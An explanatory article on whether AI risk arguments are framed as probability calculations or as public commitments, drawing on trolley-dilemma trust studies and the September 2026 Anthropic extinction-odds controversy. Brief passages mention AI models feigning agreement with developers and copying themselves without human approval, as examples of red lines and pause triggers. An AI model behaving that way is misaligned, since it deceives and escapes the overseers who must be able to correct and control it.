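# Presenting AI risk arguments as calculations or as commitments

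## What calculations and commitments are in arguments about AI risk

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do serious harm, up to and including killing everyone. Those who worry about the worst outcomes mostly fear that people will turn very capable AI into a weapon or lose control of it, the two routes described in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. No such catastrophe has happened, so anyone who warns of one, and any AI developer who wants to reassure the public, has to persuade listeners without a past example.

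Some speakers argue about AI risk with calculations. They give odds, weigh harms against benefits, or compare what happens if their company builds a system with what happens if a rival does. Others make commitments. They announce what they will never do, or what they will do if a certain danger appears, and ask the public to judge them by whether they follow through. Many speakers do both.

### Who is speaking

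Advocates, researchers and lab leaders do much of the talking, and they want different things from an audience.

Advocates campaign for limits on AI and want listeners to act. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, for instance, urges governments to reach an international agreement on limits for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Researchers study how AI systems behave and how they might fail. When speaking as researchers, they want the audience to believe a claim about as strongly as the evidence warrants, so an honest "about 5%, and I'm unsure" can succeed even if nobody acts on it.

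Lab leaders run frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They want something closer to permission, because customers, regulators and possible recruits have to trust them with a technology whose dangers they themselves describe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned odds of catastrophe of about 10–25% in interviews while continuing to develop AI. A lab leader who says 20% has to explain where the number comes from, as an advocate would, and also why the company is still building. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart of such numbers, marks speakers who build or fund the systems and describes the mark as "an observation about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty".

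One person can fill several of these roles. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose warning contributed to a public controversy over extinction odds in September 2026, wrote as both a researcher and an advocate in the same post.

### Three ways to calculate

The simplest calculation is a single probability, such as "There is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century." People in the field call such a number p(doom), meaning a speaker's personal estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating it. Each estimate depends on the speaker's judgement about such things as how soon powerful AI will arrive and how hard it will be to control.

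Speakers also disagree about what counts as doom. Some mean that everybody dies; others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. The philosopher Hilary Greaves writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that it is "not completely clear" what even the scholarly term means. This ambiguity also affects surveys. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Someone who answered 5% may have been thinking of extinction, or of a future in which humans survive but no longer decide anything.

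Expected value goes a step further, from how likely an outcome is to how much it matters. It is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the idea with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. The walker scores staying dry with an umbrella to carry at 5, getting wet at 0, and staying dry with free hands at 10. Then:

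- Take the umbrella: (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 5) = 5
- Leave it at home: (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4

So the walker should take the umbrella. But that advice depends on the walker's own scores. If the three scores were 4, 2 and 8, the walker would still rank the outcomes in the same order and the chance of rain would still be 60%, but leaving the umbrella at home would have the higher expected score, 4.4 to 4.

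Someone making an expected-value argument about AI risk might say, "Even a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million deaths on average, so almost any spending on safety is worth it," since one percent of eight billion people is 80 million. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the general rule as E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E], meaning that when only the event E can cause the loss, the expected loss is the probability of E times the average loss if E happens. The paper adds that the equation does not determine either of those two numbers. A lab leader can accept the same formula and reach the opposite conclusion by valuing the cures AI might find highly enough to outweigh the danger.

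The replaceability argument is that if one company does not build a system, another will, so the first does little harm by building it. Some speakers add that their building it even helps, because they are more careful than whoever would build it instead. This argument also weighs outcomes, but it compares only the world in which the speaker's company builds the system with the world in which a rival does, and leaves out the world in which nobody does. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the prediction about the rival.

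These sentences reflect two ways of judging an act. Consequentialist reasoning judges an act by its overall results, so a larger benefit can justify a harm. Rule-based (or "deontological") reasoning judges an act by whether it keeps to duties or limits, even where breaking them would give a better result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) uses the example of a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five dying ones. If only results count and the killing has no other effects, the surgeon should do it. On the familiar rule-based views, the surgeon must not, even if this killing would prevent several others like it. Similarly, someone who thinks building a dangerous system is wrong in itself would reject the replaceability argument that building it is excusable because a rival is ready to do so.

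Calculation and consequentialist reasoning are different things. A probability does not justify anything by itself. Someone who believes in a 10% chance of extinction can adopt the rule that no company may impose such a risk on everyone else, whatever the benefits. Speakers start trading harms against benefits only when they move on to expected value or replaceability. In psychologists' experiments, people who make such trades are often trusted less, especially when the trades involve harming some people as a means of helping more. Whether the same is true of people who talk about AI is a separate question.

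### Two ways to commit

An if-then commitment is a public pledge that if an AI model reaches a specified capability, the developer will have specified safeguards in place or will delay the work. For example, a developer might pledge, "If our model can coach a novice through making a biological weapon, we will not release it until determined users reliably fail to get that help." The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a similar case. The developer first picks a tripwire, a capability that would make the model dangerous. It then tests for that capability, generally with tasks easier than the real one, to get an early warning. Past the tripwire, the developer may offer the model only in settings where determined users would reliably fail to misuse it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the model weights (the learned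 numbers that make up the model). Until the developer can meet these conditions, it must not release the model or even keep it.

Such pledges appeal partly because people who disagree about the danger can sign the same text. Those who expect the capability soon expect the pledge to force serious safeguards soon, while those who expect it much later or never think they are agreeing to little more than some tests. Companies have made such pledges. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces a text in which organisations set their own risk thresholds and undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below them.

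A red line is an unconditional commitment not to do something, such as "We will never let our models copy themselves without a human's approval, whatever our rivals allow." The OECD's *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 guest post, describes red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions". It separates bans on how people use AI from bans on how AI systems behave. For impersonation, a ban on use forbids people to make a system mimic somebody, while a ban on behaviour requires the designer to build a system that never claims to be human, even when a user tells it to. Both kinds must be exact enough to test. According to the post, self-copying is a more promising subject for a red line than "power-seeking", which is harder to define and might cover a system gathering extra computing power for a harmless job.

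Public usage blurs red lines and if-then commitments. The same OECD post lists as a red line an agreement by ministers at Seoul to identify thresholds that AI must not cross without effective safeguards. Strictly, that is an if-then commitment. Listeners would care about the difference, because an if-then commitment lets the developer go ahead once the safeguards exist, which a red line does not.

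Speakers can promise only future actions under their own control, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains. A lab leader, for example, can promise not to train a model. An advocate who says "nobody may train this model" is demanding a rule for other people, which is legitimate but isn't a promise. Advocates and researchers can commit only to their own conduct, such as never rounding a number up for effect or never taking a lab's money.

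### One policy in two forms

The content of a sentence is what it is about, and its form, in the sense that matters for these arguments, is what the speaker is doing with it. For example, "You'll be more punctual in the future" has the same content whether it is a prediction, a command or a threat.

An old example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference. A woman sends her husband to the grocery store with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. At the checkout the two lists match. If they didn't match what was in the cart, the husband would have to change the contents of the cart, whereas the detective would have to change the list. Commitments about AI are like the husband's list, since the speaker should act to fulfill them. Calculations are mostly like the detective's, since the speaker should correct them when the facts turn out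 otherwise. The scores in an expected value are an exception because they express what the speaker cares about.

The head of a lab who favours the policy "do not train the next model yet" could present it as a calculation or as a commitment. The calculation, with invented numbers, could be: "If we train the next model now, I put the chance of a catastrophe at 4%. If we spend a year on safeguards first, I put it at 1%, and that reduction is worth far more than the year we would lose." The commitment could be: "We will not start training the next model until outside testers confirm that we can shut it down."

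A calculation tells a listener how big the speaker thinks the danger is, what the speaker weighs against it, and where to object. Someone might find 4% absurd, or think that a year without the new model would lead to more deaths than the speaker assumes. But the listener doesn't learn what the lab will be doing in six months. If new research lowers the 4% to 1%, the same reasoning would justify training at once, and a leader who did so would not be breaking a promise.

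The commitment gives the listener a fairly good idea of what the lab will do, which event will end the wait, and what would count as a breach, but it doesn't include the reasons. The speaker might put the danger at 4% or at 40%. The lab might have made the pledge because it feared a catastrophe, because a regulator pressed it, or because a shortage of chips would have delayed the training anyway.

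Advocates can separate an argument's form from its content in the same way. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that a danger may kill people even if nobody can estimate it well, and that the duty to take precautions remains without a good estimate. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that everyone act as though they had written if-then commitments in 2020. It lists behaviour that people would have named then as grounds for a pause, such as a model feigning agreement with its developers' aims. It judges that AI has since done or nearly done all of it, and concludes that companies should pause now. The argument has the form of a commitment and needs no p(doom). But no company made that pledge in 2020, so a listener cannot use it to predict what any company will do.

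### What each form is for

A calculation is useful because other people can check its assumptions, compare its result with someone else's, and expect the speaker to revise it when the evidence changes. A P(doom) given as a bare number is poorly suited to these uses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that an extinction probability can be informative if its time span, its assumptions about how people will deploy AI, its evidence and its definition of the outcome are clear. Comparing estimates requires similar care. When researchers asked the audience of a public event at Harvard a slightly reworded version of the 2023 survey question, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the mean among the researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that the self-selected audience, the rewording and the two-year gap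 all contributed to the difference.

How much justification a listener can demand for a number also depends on whether the speaker is asserting it or guessing. Someone who is only guessing doesn't owe an answer to "How do you know?" Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has put the danger at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Axios reports the remark alongside his figure. By his own account, then, the figure should not be given the authority of a measurement.

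A commitment is useful because it lets other people predict what the speaker will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) traces philosophers' interest in promises partly to how they produce trust and so help people coordinate. Promises are voluntary but binding. A speaker can withdraw an estimate alone, but only the person who received a promise can release the speaker from it. This lets a government official who puts p(doom) at zero and one who puts it at 50% both plan around a lab's pledge not to train a model before a certain test. However, circumstances may change until keeping the pledge does more harm than good.

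Candor means saying what one believes and why, including the parts that weaken one's own case. A speaker who presents a full expected-value calculation, including the awkward numbers, is being largely candid. A speaker who only makes a pledge has not lied, but has not given the reasons for it. A speaker who uses the language of rules because audiences like it, while privately planning to redo the calculation whenever convenient, is deceiving people. If listeners distrust those who trade harms against benefits, how should advocates, researchers and lab leaders change what they say about AI risk? And can public commitments earn them credibility without hiding the calculations behind those commitments?

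## Why people distrust moral calculators, and whether this reaches AI speakers

Most of the evidence that people distrust those who trade harms against benefits comes from stories about a runaway trolley. In the footbridge dilemma, a trolley is about to kill five workers, and the only way to stop it is to push a very large stranger off a bridge onto the tracks, which kills the stranger. Philosophers devised such cases to argue about when killing is permissible. Psychologists who study trust tell participants how somebody else answered the dilemma and measure what they think of that person.

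### The trolley experiments

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, reported five studies of this kind. In the first, 195 Americans read the footbridge dilemma and the answers of two people they believed were fellow participants. One had answered that the bystander should push the man, because "it is better to save five lives rather than one". The other had answered that the bystander should not, because "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences". Participants rated both people's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. The average rating was about one standard deviation higher for the person who opposed pushing (d = 1.07), and psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large.

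The 29% of these participants who approved of the push themselves did not prefer the person who shared their view, and trusted the two people about equally. This suggests that participants did not simply favor people who agreed with them.

People risk nothing by rating someone, so the researchers also used a trust game. An investor gets a small sum and decides how much to send to a partner. The experimenters multiply that amount, and the partner chooses how much to return, so an investor who expects fair treatment sends more. In a hypothetical game over 30 cents, 219 participants sent 63% of the money to the partner who had kept to the rule and 40% to the consequentialist. Another 144 participants played for real money, each with only one partner, which made it harder to guess what the researchers were comparing. They sent 59% to rule-keepers and 40% to consequentialists, an effect size of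 0.46.

People might distrust someone only for approving of a physical assault. To test this, the researchers gave 101 participants a version in which a switch opens a trapdoor under the stranger and nobody touches him. Participants still sent more money to the partner who objected, though the gap narrowed to 67% against 56%.

The penalty nearly vanished when the death was a side effect of saving the five rather than the means of saving them. In the footbridge dilemma, the stranger's body stops the trolley. In the switch dilemma, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track where one worker is standing, and the five would survive just as well if that track were empty. The researchers gave 740 people one dilemma or the other. Those who read about the footbridge rated the rule-keeper as far more trustworthy than the consequentialist (d = 0.89). Among those who read about the switch,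 the difference was negligible (d = 0.05), and 64% would rather have played the trust game with the consequentialist.

People who seem to reason in consequentialist terms lose others' trust. This trust penalty is greatest for those who endorse what psychologists call instrumental harm, which is harming some people in order to benefit more people.

The victim's wishes also affected trust. In another dilemma, a soldier is caught in a trap, and enemy troops will torture him to death if his commander leaves him alive. The researchers told 454 participants either that the soldier begged his commander to kill him or that he begged him not to. Participants gave higher ratings and more money to partners whose answer respected the soldier's wishes. Among partners who respected his wishes, the reasons they gave made no detectable difference.

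*Trust, trolleys and social dilemmas* (Bostyn and Roets, 2017) reproduced the core result of *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. FORRT's online atlas of replication attempts lists the 2017 study as a success that "clearly confirmed the main finding".

All of this concerns how trustworthy people seem, which may differ from how trustworthy they are. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are* (2018) found that players in a paid trust game expected better treatment from those who had rejected the trapdoor than they would really have got. The paper also describes an earlier experiment that found the same gap in a hypothetical trust game. In a four-person game about contributing to a common pot, however, those who had rejected the trapdoor did cooperate more, as others expected.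 So listeners who distrust a calculating speaker may be misjudging them.

### Harming some people and caring about everyone

Consequentialism permits harming someone for a greater benefit, and it also requires counting everyone's welfare equally, a stranger's as much as a grandson's. Psychologists call this second part impartial beneficence. Somebody can believe in it and still refuse to push a person off a bridge to save others. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) asked whether holding either belief makes a person less trusted.

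In their largest experiment comparing instrumental harm with impartial concern, 953 people each read one of four stories about a woman called Amy. Two stories were about instrumental harm. One was the footbridge dilemma, and in the other Amy could find a life-saving vaccine by injecting lab assistants with substances, knowing that this would kill someone. The other two were about impartial concern. In one, Amy could give $500 to her grandson for car repairs or to a charity that provides polio vaccinations in poor countries. In the other, she could spend time with her mother or help build houses for strangers. Participants then learned what another person thought Amy should do, rated that person's character and played a trust game for real money.

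Endorsing instrumental harm lowered ratings of moral character, which combined morality and trustworthiness, by about one standard deviation (d = 1.04). Endorsing impartial concern made no detectable difference (d = 0.05). The pattern was the same for how much money participants sent, but the effect was much smaller. Out of 30 cents, they sent about 20 to someone who had rejected instrumental harm and 17 to someone who had endorsed it. They sent about 18.5 whether the person had endorsed or rejected impartial concern. The three-cent gap came only from the vaccine story. The researchers suspect the footbridge story had no such effect because online participants, who take many surveys, had seen it too often.

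The result also depended on the role participants had in mind. They thought a person who put strangers ahead of family would make a worse friend and spouse (d of about 0.5 for each), but a slightly better president of the United States (d = 0.26). In a further experiment with 485 people, the advantage as president disappeared. Those participants also played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. After the vaccine story, 73% cooperated with a partner who had rejected the harm and 57% with one who had endorsed it. After the story about the $500, the figures were 71% and 72%.

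### Leaders and advisers

A stranger in an online game and a prospective spouse both have little in common with the head of a frontier lab. Two later studies come closer to that case.

Everett and colleagues (2021) tested about 23,000 people in 22 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. The study was a Registered Report, so the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. They used dilemmas about what political leaders should do, and measured trust both by asking people and by observing their behaviour. According to Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, people trusted leaders less when they endorsed instrumental harm, such as compulsory tracing devices to slow the spread of the virus. They trusted leaders more when they endorsed impartial concern, such as sending medicine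 wherever in the world it would do the most good rather than reserving it for their own citizens. Colombatto and colleagues (2023) replicated the gain from impartial concern in a study of countries that kept vaccines for themselves.

This study is especially relevant to AI because the leaders in it had power over the people who judged them, and because approving of a tracing device, a much milder imposition than a push off a bridge, still reduced trust.

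Myers and Everett studied advisers, who resemble the researchers and commentators who tell the public what to think about AI. In their first experiment, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read a dilemma, said what they would do, and then saw advice from a human expert or an AI system. Some of the advice was utilitarian, meaning it aimed at the greatest good for the greatest number. In some dilemmas, one person's death was the means of saving others, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers will not find the people hiding with it. In others, the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with several people to a room with one.

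Participants trusted utilitarian advisers less than non-utilitarian ones when the death was a means, and more when it was a side effect. But people also trust advice they agree with, and most participants agreed with diverting the gas, which caused a death as a side effect. After Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement, participants trusted the non-utilitarian adviser somewhat more in both kinds of dilemma.

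A second experiment, with 1,030 people, compared instrumental harm with impartial concern. Participants trusted utilitarian advisers less on both subjects, but after the same adjustment only the penalty for instrumental harm remained. It was much smaller than the effect of agreement (coefficients of 0.11 and 0.63), and larger for human advisers than for AI systems. Myers and Everett suggest that people already expect machines to reason in a utilitarian way and hold it against humans more. If so, people will judge a human who makes calculated arguments about AI more harshly than a chatbot that does the same.

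### Three explanations

The most direct explanation is that people fear having a partner who would sacrifice them for the greater good. Everett, Faber and colleagues point out that a strict consequentialist should steal your laptop if selling it would pay to save children's lives, whatever you two had agreed. In *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a conversation published by Edge, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman says, speaking as the consequentialist, "I might decide to break the rule in my interaction with you."

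People may also distrust moral calculators because they are hard to predict. It is easy to plan around someone who never steals, but not around someone who steals when their calculations favour it, because other people cannot see those calculations. Turpin and colleagues (2021), whose work Myers and Everett describe, found that people saw utilitarian decision-makers as less predictable and less moral than rule-keepers. When the researchers made the utilitarians seem more predictable, the difference disappeared. Theorists have reached a related result with models of people who cooperate without weighing what they might lose. Walker and colleagues (2021) found that people even prefer a predictable wrongdoer to an unpredictable one.

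Predictability cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the story of the trapped soldier, the most predictable partner was the one who believed that killing is always wrong, but many participants preferred a partner who would break that rule at the soldier's request. Myers and Everett call the evidence for predictability mixed, but note that the more recent studies favour it.

The remaining explanation is that moral calculators seem less warm. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* (2021) reports that people see rule-keepers as warm and utilitarians as competent, and that they expect a warm person to judge by rules. On this account, a person who approves of the push seems to lack a feeling that most people have, and showing that feeling should reduce the distrust.

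Everett, Pizarro and Crockett told some of their 292 participants that the other person had found the decision very difficult. These participants rated a consequentialist's moral character higher (d = 0.55), but the rise in their trustworthiness ratings was not statistically significant, and they did not send the consequentialist significantly more money.

The remedy for someone who talks about AI depends on why listeners distrust them. If listeners can't predict a lab's conduct, its leader could publish the conditions under which the lab will stop, and go on calculating within them. This would do less for listeners who fear being sacrificed, because they worry that the leader accepts any danger to them at all. If the speaker seems cold, tone matters, at least for what people say about the speaker. The experiments do not show how much each cause contributes. Warmth also matters less in some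 relationships. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett remark that people may value competence more than warmth in a lawyer, and so may sometimes prefer a consequentialist.

### When the penalty shrinks or reverses

The most serious challenge to this literature is that most of its findings may be explained by people trusting those who agree with them. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, noticed that researchers had relied heavily on dilemmas in which most people reject the sacrifice. In those dilemmas, average trust ratings would look the same whether participants preferred rule-keepers or people who agreed with them.

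In an initial pilot study of 272 people, participants who read about the footbridge put more trust in the person who refused to push, as people usually do. Others read about a dam, where somebody must flood a small town to save a larger one. Most people approve of the flooding, and participants put more trust in the person who approved of it than in the one who refused.

The main study, also a Registered Report, used one dilemma in 32 versions. A doctor in a military hospital can clear gas from a room full of patients by venting it into a room with one soldier. The versions varied in whether the gas kills, how many patients the doctor saves, whether the doctor caused the leak, whether the doctor must act or refrain from acting, and whether the harm to the soldier is a means of saving the patients or a side effect. Each of the 930 participants in the final sample played trust games with eight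 partners, four who approved of the sacrifice and four who did not, and also said what they would do themselves.

Participants favoured partners who agreed with them. Those who approved of the sacrifice trusted an approving partner 1.22 points more on a five-point scale than a refusing one, and gave the approving partner 2.66 more of their ten credits. Those who rejected the sacrifice trusted an approving partner 0.79 points less than a refusing one and gave 1.49 fewer credits. Since most participants approved, participants on average trusted the utilitarian partners more. The story's details mattered far less. Saving more patients helped the utilitarian partners a little, and whether the harm was instrumental had no detectable effect.

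This result conflicts with the contrast between the footbridge and switch cases, but the study has weaknesses. Bostyn and colleagues concede that their main study used only one dilemma. They also excluded 470 of the 1,400 people they recruited, mostly for failing a comprehension question that may have been confusing, although the main results hold with everyone included. Their version of instrumental harm was also subtle. The doctor's alarm leads an unsuspecting soldier to switch on the ventilation, which draws the gas into his own room. In the other version, the alarm starts the ventilation automatically. Readers could easily miss this difference, whereas the instrumental harm in the footbridge case is obvious.

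Everett, Pizarro and Crockett had tested for an effect of agreement and mostly found none. Even among people who thought the push "not at all wrong", 35% preferred to play with the partner who opposed it. Bostyn and colleagues reply that the effect does appear in the same group's later experiments. Myers and Everett's results best fit a position between the two, in which agreement accounts for most of the differences in trust and endorsing instrumental harm lowers trust by a further, smaller amount.

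### From trolleys to AI

The argument that the trust penalty will reach people who talk about AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People distrust those who endorse instrumental harm.
2. People who calculate about AI risk resemble those who endorse instrumental harm.
3. So people will distrust those who calculate about AI risk.

None of the experiments described here showed participants a person talking about AI risk. The AI advisers in Myers and Everett's work gave advice on dilemmas involving babies and poison gas. The conclusion is therefore an inference, and it could be wrong if any of its premises are.

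The first premise is sound when harm is used as a means and most of the audience rejects that harm. It is doubtful when most of the audience approves of it. The second premise is too broad, because "calculating about AI risk" covers people who do very different things. The differences that matter most are whether the speaker only states a risk or uses it to argue for going ahead, and whether the speaker is building the technology.

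| | Only states a risk | Uses the risk in a case for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not build AI** | A professor says, "I put the chance of catastrophe at 10%." The speaker approves of no harm, so the experiments hardly apply. | An economist says, "A 10% risk is worth taking for the cures AI could bring." This resembles most of the trolley experiments, in which participants judged someone who said what another person should do. |
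| **Builds AI** | A lab leader says, "I put the chance of catastrophe at 10%," and the lab goes on training models. The resemblance is partial, because listeners have to infer the approval from the conduct. | A lab leader says, "A 10% risk is worth taking, so we are going ahead." This resembles the pandemic study, because the speaker has power over the people at risk. |

In the trolley studies, the people whom participants distrusted had taken a side, either by saying what somebody should do or by doing it themselves. The professor gives a number without recommending anything, so these studies give no reason to expect listeners to distrust the professor. Listeners may well do so for other reasons, perhaps because the figure seems made up or the warning seems exaggerated.

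It is less clear how people judge a lab leader who states a risk without explaining why they accept it, as several heads of frontier labs do. Many listeners may infer that the leader thinks the danger is real and has decided to expose the rest of us to it. The experiments don't show whether listeners make this inference, or whether they would then react as they would to an open statement, because participants always learned which side the other person had taken. Giving no reason might even be worse than stating one, because people couldn't predict what the leader would do.

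The resemblance is closest on the right-hand side of the table, but it is incomplete even there. A catastrophe would be a side effect of building powerful AI, not the means by which labs propose to cure diseases, just as the lone worker's death is a side effect of diverting the trolley. In the 2016 experiments, approving of a death as a side effect barely reduced trust. Strictly speaking, then, even the lab leader who says the risk is worth taking is not endorsing instrumental harm.

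Other features of the AI case make it more like the footbridge dilemma. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett discuss Baumard and Sheskin's proposal for why people accept the switch but not the push. In the switch dilemma, all six workers are already on the tracks and chance decides which way the trolley runs. The man on the bridge was safe until somebody decided to use him. People who hear that a company is running a 10% risk of killing everyone may see themselves as the man on the bridge, since they were safe from this danger until the company created it. Nobody asked them, either, and in the soldier experiments the victim's wishes mattered.

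Trolley cases also differ in that the person on the tracks certainly dies, whereas the lab leader accepts a chance of disaster. In the trolley stories, the people who die are never among those who benefit, but an AI developer can say that the people at risk also stand to gain the cures. That makes the case look more like a dangerous operation, except that surgeons ask their patients for consent and AI developers don't ask the people they put at risk.

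Unlike the person in the experiments who approves of the push, a company that goes ahead with a dangerous technology expects to make money from it. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett cite Kreps and Monin (2014), who found that people who make consequentialist arguments seem more self-interested than people who appeal to rules. A lab leader who argues from benefits may therefore make people suspect both that the lab would sacrifice others and that it is calculating in its own favour. Different language might ease the first suspicion, but the company would still expect to profit.

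If Bostyn and colleagues are right about agreement, the form of the argument matters less than its conclusion. An audience that already wants the cures and thinks the risk worth running would trust a lab leader who says so, and might think less of one who refused to go ahead. An audience that considers the risk outrageous would distrust that leader however they argued. The dam may also be a better model than the footbridge, because flooding a town is the kind of decision governments make about whole populations, and participants preferred the person who would flood it. But the compulsory tracing devices in the pandemic study were also a policy for whole populations, and participants trusted leaders less for endorsing them.

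Advocates of caution don't fit into the right-hand column, since they calculate to stop something. An expected-value argument for spending more on safety counts every person on Earth equally. That is closer to impartial concern, which raised trust in political leaders and made no difference to the moral ratings of ordinary people. Advocates would come closer to the distrusted cases if they used the same argument to defend imposing something on particular people, such as compulsory monitoring of everyone's computer use, which would resemble the tracing devices.

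## Stating a probability of extinction

An insurer who puts a driver's chance of a crash this year at 5% can base the figure on records of how often similar drivers have crashed. No such records exist for human extinction, so someone who gives a p(doom) of 10% is stating how strongly they believe that a catastrophe will happen. They are about as confident of it as of drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. The number doesn't show whether that confidence comes from years of technical work or from a passing mood.

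It is also hard to show that such an estimate was wrong. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, another puts it at zero, and you think each is equally likely to be right. If everyone is alive ten years later, you should favour the second forecaster by only about 53 to 47, because the first also thought survival very likely. If everyone is dead, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock holds forecasters to account by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026) observes in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast concerns the death of all humans.

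### Outcome, time span and condition

The time span changes what a figure means. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over the ten years from September 2026 would come to about 1% a year, and about 4% by the end of 2030. A 10% chance by the end of 2030 would, at a constant yearly rate, come to about 22% over the ten years.

Speakers may also give a probability that assumes something, most often that somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Suppose two people think only superintelligence could kill everyone. One puts the chance that somebody builds it within ten years at 20%, and the chance that it then kills everyone at 50%. The other is certain that somebody will build it in that time and puts the chance that it kills everyone at 10%. Both have a p(doom) of 10% for the decade, but the first thinks superintelligence would be five times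 as likely to kill everyone if somebody built it.

The four figures below differ in all these respects. The first is from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. The second is from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and appears in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The third, which Harford reports, comes from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of various disasters. The fourth is the median answer in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll of Americans.

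| Who | Figure | Outcome | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | none stated |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | none stated |
| AI forecasters, 2026 | under 5% | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | none stated |
| American public | 11% | extinction or substantial loss of human power | none stated | humanity develops very advanced AI |

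Hubinger and Amodei don't contradict each other, because things could go really badly without everybody dying. But Hubinger does contradict the AI forecasters. If AI killed everyone by 2036, it would have killed a billion people by 2050, so nobody can consistently think the first is more than 10% likely and the second less than 5% likely. The members of the public were asked about a world that already has very advanced AI, so one of them could answer 11% and still think the real danger is tiny because they don't expect such AI to arrive.

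Even experts' estimates of extinction risk can depend on how the question is worded. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that the typical answer in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers was 5% for AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. But extinction through loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall.

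### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and both were "gambling with our lives". He claimed that OpenAI's staff did not understand how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff did but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would act responsibly.

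In his most widely shared sentence, he wrote that his colleagues building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He gave no probability, but added that this was not a marketing stunt and that executives who sounded measured in the press had told him in private that they were afraid.

Hubinger gave a probability the next day. He replied that "Jacob is correct here" and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on course to find one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reproduces these posts. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that his estimate was personal, not a company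 forecast.

Hubinger later narrowed the claim, saying that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* quotes the clarification. The original post did not include this condition, so someone who read only that post could reasonably have thought he meant current chatbots.

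Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps within a few years. "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," he wrote. If he is right, Hubinger's concern is not unusual, and the people with the most power to slow the work are also the most worried about it. But this was one employee's impression of his colleagues, and he said he was writing in a personal capacity. The phrase "similarly bad outcomes" is also vague. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) asks, "What outcomes are *similarly* bad to human extinction?"

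Coxon told Axios on Wednesday that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which takes six months. He had stayed four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop*. Leaving early is fairly good evidence that he was sincere, because somebody who only wanted to make money from the company's reputation would have waited two more months, but it isn't evidence that he was right about AI. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, and Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* notes that speaking out against AI companies can lead to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs.

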